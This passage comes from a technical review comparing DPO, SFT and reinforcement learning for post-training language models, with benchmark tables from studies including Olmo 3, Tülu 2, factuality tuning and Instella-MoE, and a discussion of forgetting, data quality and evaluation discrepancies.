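Plain DPO beat SFT on the science questions but lost to it on both mathematics sets. With the SFT term added, one round of DPO beat SFT by 8 points on GSM8K and 5 on ARC-Challenge. Its 0.9-point lead on MATH is small enough to be chance. A fourth round raised the GSM8K score to 81.6, but this is not a fair comparison with SFT's 65.2, because SFT got only one round. Doubling the SFT data raised SFT's GSM8K score to 66.9.

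The gains also shrank quickly. On GSM8K, successive rounds added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. On ARC-Challenge, the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model stopped getting many of the training questions wrong.

Pang and colleagues took majority votes over 32 samples, which gives partial evidence, though they did not measure pass@k. Before training, the model's most common answer was right on 70.7% of GSM8K problems. If training had only made the model give its usual answer more reliably, single-attempt accuracy should have ended up near that figure. It reached 81.6%, so training must have changed which answer the model favours on roughly a tenth of the problems. It remains unknown whether this is a capability gain, because the right answer may already have been among the 32 samples without winning the vote. On ARC-Challenge, pass@k would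 be uninformative, since 32 random guesses among four options almost always include the right one.

### Why plain DPO fell short

During plain DPO on GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely, especially when the model had first been trained on them with SFT. This is the likelihood displacement described earlier. With the SFT term, the chosen solutions became more likely and the margin still grew.

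The SFT term can matter even though it is small. For a chosen solution of 150 tokens, it raises the solution's log-probability with a weight of 1/150, or 0.0067. With beta at 0.1, DPO's weight starts at 0.05, about seven times as large, but it shrinks as the margin grows and equals the SFT weight at a margin of 2.6. Beyond that margin, the SFT term does more than DPO to keep the chosen solution likely.

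SFT alone had the opposite fault, since training on the right solutions also made the wrong ones more likely, by nearly as much. The feature model doesn't predict this, but part of the cause may be the sampling temperature of 0.8, which favours tokens to which the model already gives high probability. Solutions sampled this way are more typical than the model's ordinary output, so SFT on them would make typical text more likely, whether or not it is correct.

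Later experiments suggest that the benefit of the SFT term depends on the starting model. Lanchantin and colleagues added it to online and semi-online DPO on mathematics and saw no benefit. In their runs, the chosen solutions had not lost much probability even without the term. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that the term lowered scores after three passes of SFT and suggests that it helps mainly when the starting model has had too little SFT.

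The same work varied the number of solutions sampled per problem. With 6 solutions per problem, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 82.0 on GSM8K and 49.2 on MATH. With 12, it scored 83.5 and 51.2. Increasing the number to 30 added only 0.4 points on GSM8K and nothing on MATH.

### Marking the first wrong step

The final answer to a long solution doesn't identify which steps are wrong. If a solution has eight steps and the first mistake is in the sixth, DPO on whole solutions lowers the probability of all eight, including the five correct ones. Other pairs will raise the probability of some of those steps again, but only if the same steps appear in correct solutions.

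Step-level DPO puts the problem and the five correct steps into the prompt. The rejected answer is the faulty sixth step, and the chosen answer is a correct sixth step, which the model can often produce by retrying from the same point. Training no longer pushes the probability of the five correct steps up or down, for the same reason the shared "I'm" dropped out of the Athene example.

Step-level training requires finding the mistake in a solution, which a program that checks only final answers can't do directly. The mistake can be located approximately by sampling several continuations from each point in the solution. If continuations from the end of step five often reach the right answer and continuations from the end of step six never do, the mistake is probably in step six. This requires much more sampling. The two answers in each resulting pair may also be very similar, perhaps differing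 in one digit, and Razin and colleagues found that the chosen answer's probability falls most when the network represents the two answers similarly. A step-level recipe may therefore need an SFT term more than an ordinary one does.

### Offline and online DPO

Zhu's claim that online DPO improves capability further is better supported than most of his rule. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, varying how often they updated the model that wrote the solutions. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to one prompt, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. They trained separate models on ordinary user requests, using a reward model to judge the answers. The last column shows those models' scores on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o compares answers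 to difficult requests.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | too unstable |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 | not run | not run | not run | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
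| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO also learned from the model's own solutions, all written before training began. Its shortfall of 3 to 5 points in mathematics therefore comes from stale data, not from another writer's style. The NuminaMath gap is the most reliable, with an error of about half a point on each score. These errors account for randomness in sampling answers but not in training, so a repeat run could shift the figures further.

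In mathematics, refreshing the model that generates the solutions every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update, so a cluster can generate solutions for the next 100 updates in parallel. On user requests, training was too unstable at that interval with the settings used. GRPO and online DPO did about equally well in mathematics, even though GRPO learns from the whole group of answers and DPO from two. Using every right-and-wrong pair in the group did not substantially change DPO's results.

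Kim and colleagues give a theoretical reason why fresh samples help. Under their assumptions, a DPO update makes an answer more likely if it wins comparisons more often than the model's current margins imply, and less likely if it wins less often. An answer that appears in no pair gets no update. With fixed pairs, learning stops once the margins fit the recorded wins, and mistakes the model develops during training never appear in a pair. Fresh sampling adds those mistakes as rejected answers.

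Lanchantin's experiments have no SFT arm. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) includes one, though on simpler tasks. In one experiment, the ideal answer was as short as possible, which the starting model rarely wrote. DPO clearly beat fine-tuning on only the chosen answers, and DPO on fresh samples beat offline DPO, reinforcement learning and SFT-like training on fresh samples. In another experiment, the ideal answer was of average length, which the model often wrote, and all the methods did about equally well.

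They conclude that when good answers lie far from what the model usually writes, fresh samples and rejected answers each help, and using both helps more. This is true of hard mathematics, but length is easier to change, because any model can stop sooner and each slightly shorter answer is an improvement. A model that never finds the key idea of a proof may have no such series of small improvements to follow.

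Online training may also lower pass@k at large k even as it raises pass@1, as Yue and colleagues saw with GRPO, because a model whose attempts are all alike gains little from a second attempt. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible and low when the model is nearly certain. In mathematics, entropy fell sharply under online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO. (The measurement could not detect a fall under offline DPO, because it used the sampled solutions, which in that case came from the starting model.) Lanchantin's team reported average accuracy over 50 solutions per problem, and calculating pass@50 from the same samples would test whether pass@k fell too.

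### Comparisons from 2026

Two newer studies compare SFT, offline DPO and online reinforcement learning. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2 before training, 49.1 after DPO, 54.4 after SFT and 58.0 after a GRPO variant. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.8 before training, 76.4 after SFT and 83.9 after DPO. Li attributes the reversed order of SFT and DPO to model size.

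Answer format accounts for part of DPO's lead over SFT at 7 billion parameters. Reading the final answer more leniently adds 3.9 points to SFT's score, about half of that lead. At 3 billion, the untrained model scored 10.7 under strict marking and 62.9 under lenient marking. The strict scores after training, 18.4 for SFT and 14.4 for DPO, therefore mostly measure whether the model learned the format. On the harder MATH problems, five methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of each other.

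The training data also differed, since SFT used the dataset's own solutions and DPO used pairs that the model had written. All methods also shared one learning rate. Li's most useful result for a developer is that no modified version of the DPO loss beat the original by a statistically significant amount across 100 training runs at 1.5 billion parameters. One version, SimPO, did significantly worse.

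When the starting model is stronger, further training may have little room to raise GSM8K accuracy but plenty of room to lower it. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) starts from a model that already solves 94.0% of the problems. Accuracy was 94.2% after DPO, 93.7% after online GRPO and 87.6% after SFT. On AIME 2026, which has only 30 problems, online GRPO solved one more problem than the starting model, DPO one fewer and SFT three fewer.

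SFT used ten times DPO's learning rate and about forty times as many examples, so the paper treats the gap as only suggestive. Most of DPO's lead comes from SFT making the model worse, as in Geng's experiment on weak answers.

### Factual accuracy

A program can check a biography by splitting it into claims and checking each one. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built preference pairs this way for Llama models with 7 billion parameters. The model wrote 10 short biographies of each of 296 people and 6 answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 split every text into claims, and a small fact-checking model checked each claim against Wikipedia. The chosen text in each pair had the higher share of supported claims.

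A second scoring method needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as where the person was born, and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer. This measures the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for true claims.

The test used 59 other people and 50 other medical conditions. These are the average numbers of correct and incorrect facts per answer.

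| Training | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Medicine: correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, SFT | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 1, DPO with Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 1, DPO with confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2, SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2, DPO with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2, DPO with confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

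Training can reduce errors by getting a model to replace false claims with correct ones or to make fewer claims, and both happened. After training with Wikipedia scores, Llama 1's biographies shrank from about 26 claims to 19, and nearly all the lost claims were false. Llama 2's grew from 17 claims to 19, with 5 more correct facts and 3 fewer errors. Training with confidence scores mainly taught the models to say less in biographies. Llama 1, for example, made 9 fewer errors but also stated 3 fewer correct facts.

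Llama 2 probably learned nothing new about the people in the test, since none of them were in the training pairs. The extra correct facts must have come from pretraining, so the improvement is better described as a change of behaviour, though a very useful one. The counts also weight every fact equally, so a model could raise its score by replacing a precise date with something safe and obvious, and the totals would not show it.

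The researchers used the same Wikipedia checker for training and testing, which risks rewarding errors that the checker misses. They therefore had people check some of the answers. For Llama 1, the share of facts that people judged correct rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers, so most of the improvement is real.

The comparison with SFT is weaker than it looks in the table. The SFT model was trained on all the sampled texts, both accurate and inaccurate, and DPO then started from that model. Tian and colleagues show that DPO improved on the SFT model, but SFT on only the most accurate texts might have done so too.

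Where the chosen answers come from seems to matter more than the loss. In *FLAME* (2024), a pretrained model wrote more accurate biographies when it could consult retrieved documents. Yet SFT on these biographies produced a less factual model, and DPO with them as the chosen answers and the unaided biographies as the rejected ones produced a model that made up even more. DPO on unaided biographies alone, ranked by their share of supported claims, made the model more factual.

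A likely explanation is that the retrieved facts were often ones the model did not know. Training on a few examples can teach the habit of stating precise details, but it can't easily teach thousands of separate facts, so the model has to invent the details when no document is available. Accurate texts that the model wrote unaided mostly contain facts it already knows.

### Which method forgets less

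Training on a new task can damage old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO. They then tested general knowledge, instruction following, programming and other skills. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO had lost much less of these other skills than those trained with SFT.

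In GRPO, unlike ordinary SFT, the model writes its own training answers and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers trained four versions of the model on the chemistry questions.

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT: forgot more | SimPO: forgot more |
| Fresh answers from the model | SFT on fresh right answers: forgot less | GRPO: forgot less |

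The difference came from the fresh samples, not the wrong answers. This is evidence against the idea that a contrastive loss protects old skills by itself. But the contrastive method here was SimPO, which has no reference model, and its wrong answers came from an outside model. DPO on a model's own answers might give results closer to those in the bottom row.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result by how far training moves the model's answers on the new task, measured by KL divergence. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, a second correct answer 10% and a wrong answer 60%. The smallest change by this measure that makes the model always right is to drop the wrong answer and keep the other two in proportion, at 75% and 25%, which gives a divergence of 0.92. SFT on a teacher who always writes the second answer also makes the model always right, but it moves the two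 correct answers to 0% and 100%, a divergence of 2.3.

The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The researchers also calculated which correct labels would change the small network least and used SFT to train it on them. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The choice of answers can therefore matter more than whether the loss comes from SFT or reinforcement learning.

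A model can lose existing skills even when it trains on fresh samples of its own answers. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on user requests alone, the model's Arena-Hard score rose from 27.8 to 50.4, but its MATH500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on mathematics first didn't help, because the later training on user requests lowered its MATH500 score to 33.3. Training on both kinds of prompt at once avoided the loss, and the model scored 57.3 on MATH500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

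## Released models measured before and after DPO

Some developers publish a model's weights after each stage of post-training, so anyone can test the same model before and after DPO. This comparison shows the effect of the whole DPO stage, but doesn't isolate the effect of the DPO loss. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote most of the answers for SFT, while Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers for DPO. About 34,000 of the 200,000 DPO prompts came from collections that SFT had not used. Ettinger and colleagues also chose the DPO learning rate and the amount of data using scores on their own evaluation suite, so part of a gain could come from selecting a favourable run.

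### Tülu 2 and Tülu 3

Early evidence suggested that DPO changed models' behaviour. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained Tülu 2 by running SFT on Llama 2 models of three sizes with 326,154 examples, then DPO with three passes over UltraFeedback. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared each answer with one from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

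| Test | 7B: SFT | DPO | 13B: SFT | DPO | 70B: SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 | 85.1 | 78.9 | 89.5 | 86.6 | 95.1 |
| MMLU | 50.4 | 50.7 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K | 34.0 | 34.5 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 48.5 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 68.4 | 66.0 |
| HumanEval, pass@10 | 36.9 | 40.0 | 49.0 | 48.9 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Toxic answers (lower is better) | 7.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

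AlpacaEval scores rose by 11.2, 10.6 and 8.5 points, while MMLU scores moved by at most 0.5. Ivison and colleagues inferred that DPO does not significantly change what a model can do. (It did hurt the models on a multilingual test.)

The 13B model's 3.5-point rise on GSM8K is only weak evidence of an exception. Every GSM8K score in the paper is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 problems. With that sample, the rise is seven extra correct answers, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 70B model answered three fewer problems correctly after DPO. The 7B model's gain on HumanEval is a little more interesting because it is in pass@10, but it amounts to about five of 164 programming problems, and the larger models had no similar gain.

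Ivison and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of the comparison because UltraFeedback contained some TruthfulQA prompts. Pan and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and found DPO's largest advantage over SFT on TruthfulQA. Contamination may have inflated those scores, unless the team had removed the shared prompts.

By 2024, with Tülu 3, DPO was also raising scores on knowledge and mathematics tests. Geng and colleagues found that DPO on the official Tülu 3 preference data raised the SFT model's average score by 5.8 points, with only about a third of the gain coming from AlpacaEval 2.

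### Olmo 3's reasoning models

Most developers of open reasoning models still skipped preference tuning in 2025. OpenThoughts3 and s1 were trained with only SFT. SmolLM3, a small open model from that year, was trained with SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. Its developers also built preference pairs from stronger and weaker reasoning models.

Ettinger and colleagues used DPO specifically to raise capability. Their Think models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In each preference pair, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen reasoning and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected reasoning. The table gives scores after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and IFBench tests instruction following that a program can check.

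| Test | 7B: SFT | DPO | Final | 32B: SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| PopQA | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
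| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

DPO raised scores on hard mathematics, logic puzzles and programming at both model sizes. It left MMLU scores unchanged and made the models slightly worse at following exact instructions, though reinforcement learning then raised instruction-following scores above their level before DPO. (In another table in the same report, the 32B model's IFEval score falls less, from 83.7 to 82.3.) Across sixteen tests, excluding safety, the average rise was about 2 points at each size.

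The larger gains are well above the variation between repeated tests of the same model, which was about 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.5 on AIME 2024, where the team averages 32 attempts per problem. These figures don't measure how much the scores would differ after a second training run.

The 4-point gain on PopQA is surprising, because the benchmark asks for facts about obscure entities and the preference pairs were not meant to teach any. The scoring program checks whether the right answer appears anywhere in the response, so a model that mentions more candidate answers can score higher without knowing more, though nobody has shown that this happened.

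### More imitation made the model worse

For the 7B reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues ran a control experiment that most released models lack. They trained a development version that had finished SFT in two separate ways, with more SFT on the chosen answers and with DPO on the preference pairs.

| Model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
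| Qwen3-32B, the chosen writer | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected writer | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 55.8 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

Fine-tuning on only the chosen answers lowered all ten scores. DPO's gain here therefore can't come simply from imitating a new teacher or from extra training, and the rejected answers must have helped. But most of the 8.4-point gap between the methods comes from SFT making the model worse, as in Geng and colleagues' experiment on weak answers, and only 2.6 points come from DPO improving it.

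The damage from SFT is odd because Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers, beats the Olmo model on all ten tests. Imitating worse models explains the harm in Geng's SFT runs, but not here. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the chosen answers were weaker than the ones the model had already seen in SFT. This is plausible because the team had removed new Python solutions that failed tests and instruction-following answers that broke their constraints from the SFT data. It filtered the chosen DPO answers only by topic and for mentions of other model identities, so Qwen's mistakes would have stayed in. Alternatively, the learning rate may have been too high for a model that had finished SFT, in which case fresh answers from the original teachers would also have done damage.

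Ettinger and colleagues have the best evidence from a released model that DPO can add capability. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the 7B model's pass@k was higher after DPO than before it for k up to 32. Its next-token probabilities had become more concentrated, so the improvement did not come from more varied guessing. They conclude that DPO expanded the range of problems the model could solve, rather than only raising pass@1 toward the existing pass@k.

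But 32 attempts is too few to settle this. Suppose the SFT model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and the DPO model in 6%. The chance of at least one success in 32 attempts rises from 48% to 86%, so pass@32 rises a lot even though both models can solve the problem. Yue and colleagues sampled hundreds of answers per problem and saw base models catch up with trained ones only at larger k. The same test on Olmo 3's public checkpoints would take a lot of compute, since each answer can run to 32,768 tokens, but it would need no new training.

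### Much larger gains for the models that answer directly

Olmo 3 Instruct answers without a long chain of reasoning. Its preference data includes pairs judged by a GPT model as well as the strong-and-weak Qwen pairs, which Qwen wrote with its reasoning mode off. The last column of the table gives Qwen3-32B's scores, also with reasoning mode off.

| Test | 7B: SFT | DPO | Final | 32B: SFT | DPO | Final | Qwen3-32B |
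|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 84.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 21.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 | 80.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 18.0 | 28.4 | 32.9 | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 57.5 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.8 |
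| PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 31.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 67.9 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 81.6 |

DPO raised the average score on the same sixteen tests by about 8 points for the 7B model and 11 for the 32B model. Taken alone, the scores in the table look like a large gain in capability. The 7B model's AIME score, for example, almost tripled.

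Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the pretrained base model, because this raised scores by about 3 points on average. At 7 billion parameters, that Think model solved 57.6% of AIME 2025 attempts. SFT on short answers lowered the score to 7.2%, DPO raised it to 20.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 32.5%, still far below the Think model's score. On BIG-Bench Hard, the score fell from 84.1 to 51.0 after SFT on short answers, then rose to 69.3 after DPO.

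Much of the Instruct gain therefore probably comes from DPO restoring some of the ability the model lost during SFT. SFT had taught the model to answer briefly, which left it little room to work through hard problems. Users still get a much better model, but DPO might improve a model much less if SFT hadn't weakened it in this way.

Learning from a better teacher could also explain part of the 7B result, since the trained model scores close to Qwen3-32B on AIME and level with it on ZebraLogic. SFT on the same chosen answers would show how much of the result this explains. The trained 32B model overtook Qwen on MATH, AIME, BIG-Bench Hard and especially ZebraLogic, where it scored 51.1 against Qwen's 28.4. Recovery can explain that lead, which is hard to explain by imitation.

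### What the pairs contain and when to stop

A score after DPO also depends on when training stopped. Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of strong-and-weak pairs and found that scores on AlpacaEval 2 and ZebraLogic rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data either had no effect or lowered them. Scores on AIME 2024 were still rising when the other two began to fall. The researchers therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

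This is consistent with the overshoot expected from the DPO loss. A developer who cares about chat would stop training earlier than one who cares about competition mathematics, so the two would report different effects of DPO from the same run.

The subject of the prompts did not reliably predict what the model learned. Adding more programming prompts lowered programming scores. What the model learns depends on how the two answers to a prompt differ, and two answers to a programming question may differ mostly in length or layout.

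The team also compared sources of pairs, starting from a development version of the 7B Instruct model after SFT.

| Preference data | Average of nine tests | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 23.8 |
| Pairs made for OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 35.2 |
| Judged pairs, newer writers and judge | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 47.5 |
| The same, always including weak writers | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 44.4 |
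| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| Strong-and-weak Qwen pairs | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 46.1 |
| Qwen pairs and judged pairs together | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 49.8 |

Using newer models to write and judge the answers did not raise the average score. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the newer writers were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed in quality. Deliberately making the rejected answers worse then raised the average by 2 points, which supports Geng's view of the quality gap over Pan's.

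The evidence that the two kinds of pairs complement each other is weaker than it looks, because BIG-Bench Hard supplies 1.9 of the 2.8 points that the combination gains over the Qwen pairs alone. On that test, the combination scored more than 13 points higher than either source alone. The model could have started giving its answers in a form that the marking program could read, so the outputs are worth checking before anyone bases a training recipe on this result.

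### DPO as preparation for reinforcement learning

Ettinger and colleagues tested whether DPO is redundant when reinforcement learning follows it. They ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on the 7B reasoning model, from the SFT checkpoint and from the DPO checkpoint. They first removed problems that the starting model already solved easily.

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
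|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

The full sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR did best. RLVR added 1.8 points to the SFT model and 1.4 to the DPO model, which finished higher because it started higher. Ettinger and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning yielding greater improvements after DPO, but the gain was smaller.

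How much of its early lead the DPO model kept depended on the test. It kept its lead on AlpacaEval 2, which this training did little to improve. The two models scored about the same on OMEGA, a mathematics test whose problem types appear in the RLVR data, and the SFT model nearly caught up on AIME 2025. These are single runs, and a third of the final 2.2-point lead comes from GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which repeated tests of one model vary by about 1.5 points.

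Longer reinforcement learning might close the gap further. After the first release, the team continued reinforcement learning on the 32B reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. AIME 2025 rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and IFBench from 47.6 to 68.1, and overall performance had not fully levelled off when they stopped. DPO seems to run out of useful signal much sooner. However, trying a full range of DPO learning rates for the 32B model took only about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, whereas the first round of reinforcement learning took about five days. Even if reinforcement learning alone could eventually reach the same scores, DPO would achieve part of the improvement with much less compute.

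For the Instruct models, the highest-scoring DPO checkpoint was not the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so the Qwen pairs trained the Instruct models toward longer answers as well as better ones. The team removed chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote shorter answers and scored lower on mathematics after DPO, but it trained more steadily during reinforcement learning and scored higher afterward. The team attributes this to the 7B model's limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning, because a concise model can do more within that limit.

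### When the loss falls and the scores fall too

Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, applied much of the Olmo 3 recipe, including its strong-and-weak reasoning pairs, to a mixture-of-experts model. DPO training converged normally, but the model performed worse than the SFT checkpoint. The same recipe had not caused this problem in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

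Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 64 small networks called routed experts, and a router sends each token to six of them. Training uses load balancing to stop the router from overusing a few experts. It slightly adjusts a bias on each expert after every step and adds a small loss that also encourages even use.

Liu and colleagues had set up the balancing for pretraining and SFT. Their DPO learning rate was 0.00000008, 1,250 times smaller than their SFT rate, so the weights barely changed while the balancing kept moving tokens to different experts. By the end of DPO, 54% of tokens had a different top expert than after SFT, so many were in effect going through experts that had not learned to handle them.

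When the team switched load balancing off during DPO, only 5% of tokens changed their top expert and the scores improved. The average over twelve tests rose from 71.6 after SFT to 72.7 after DPO, then to 73.2 after the final stage. LiveCodeBench rose by 4.7 points, GPQA by 3.3 and AlpacaEval 2 by 5.9, while IFEval fell by 4.4. The pattern is similar in Olmo 3's reasoning models, but the two results are less independent than they seem because both teams used the same kind of preference pairs.

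The failed run is better evidence about the routing than about DPO itself, but it shows that DPO loss can fall without the model improving, even without likelihood displacement.

Reinforcement learning on instruction following alone raised IFEval from 77.1 to 84.1 but cut AIME 2025 from 73.2 to 65.2. For the final stage, Liu and colleagues therefore went back to the DPO model and trained it on its own answers, with two frozen models scoring each token. The model trained on instruction following scored answers to instruction-following prompts, and a copy of the DPO model scored everything else. The resulting model kept most of the IFEval gain, reaching 83.7, and reached 73.4 on AIME 2025.

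### The same checkpoints in another laboratory

Liu and colleagues also tested the published 7B Olmo 3 Think checkpoints and found almost no benefit from DPO, with the average over their twelve tests rising from 69.3 to 69.8. The rise is 2.3 points when calculated from Ettinger and colleagues' own scores on tests with the same names.

| Test | Olmo team: SFT | DPO | Instella team: SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
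| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 43.0 | 45.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 81.9 | 77.3 |

The checkpoints are public, so the difference in results should come from the testing. The LiveCodeBench scores are so far apart that the problems or the marking must differ. On AIME, the SFT model scored about 6 points higher in the Instella team's tests than in the Olmo team's, and most of DPO's advantage disappeared. The Olmo team's setup may have cut off or misread more of the SFT model's answers, and DPO may have fixed that problem without improving the reasoning. Comparing the raw outputs would settle whether this happened. Until someone does, the 2-point gain for the 7B reasoning model is less certain than its small testing error suggests, but the drop on IFEval appears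 in both sets of results.

### Why the verdict changed after 2023

Tülu 2's developers thought DPO did not change capabilities, but Olmo 3's developers, several of whom had worked on both models, used it to raise them. The tests partly explain this difference. Tülu 2's GSM8K prompt contained eight worked examples and its BIG-Bench Hard prompt contained three, which showed the model how to set out its working. The Olmo 3 evaluations contain no examples. A model that had learned from DPO to reason step by step without prompting would improve on the newer tests and change little on the older ones.

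The Tülu 2 and Olmo 3 teams both used MMLU. DPO changed scores by at most 0.5 points in Tülu 2 and by 0.1 in Olmo 3's reasoning models. Only Olmo 3's Instruct models gained noticeably, by 2 to 3 points.

The data also changed. Tülu 2 was trained on a general collection of judged answers, while Olmo 3's developers built pairs to differ in reasoning ability and drew many of the prompts from mathematics, programming and science. Newer data is only part of the explanation, because older-style data also produced a substantial gain when the starting model was newer. The pairs made for OLMo 2, with a method similar to UltraFeedback's, raised the development version of Olmo 3 Instruct by 3.6 points on average and by 5.8 on MATH. The final mixture raised it by 8.5.

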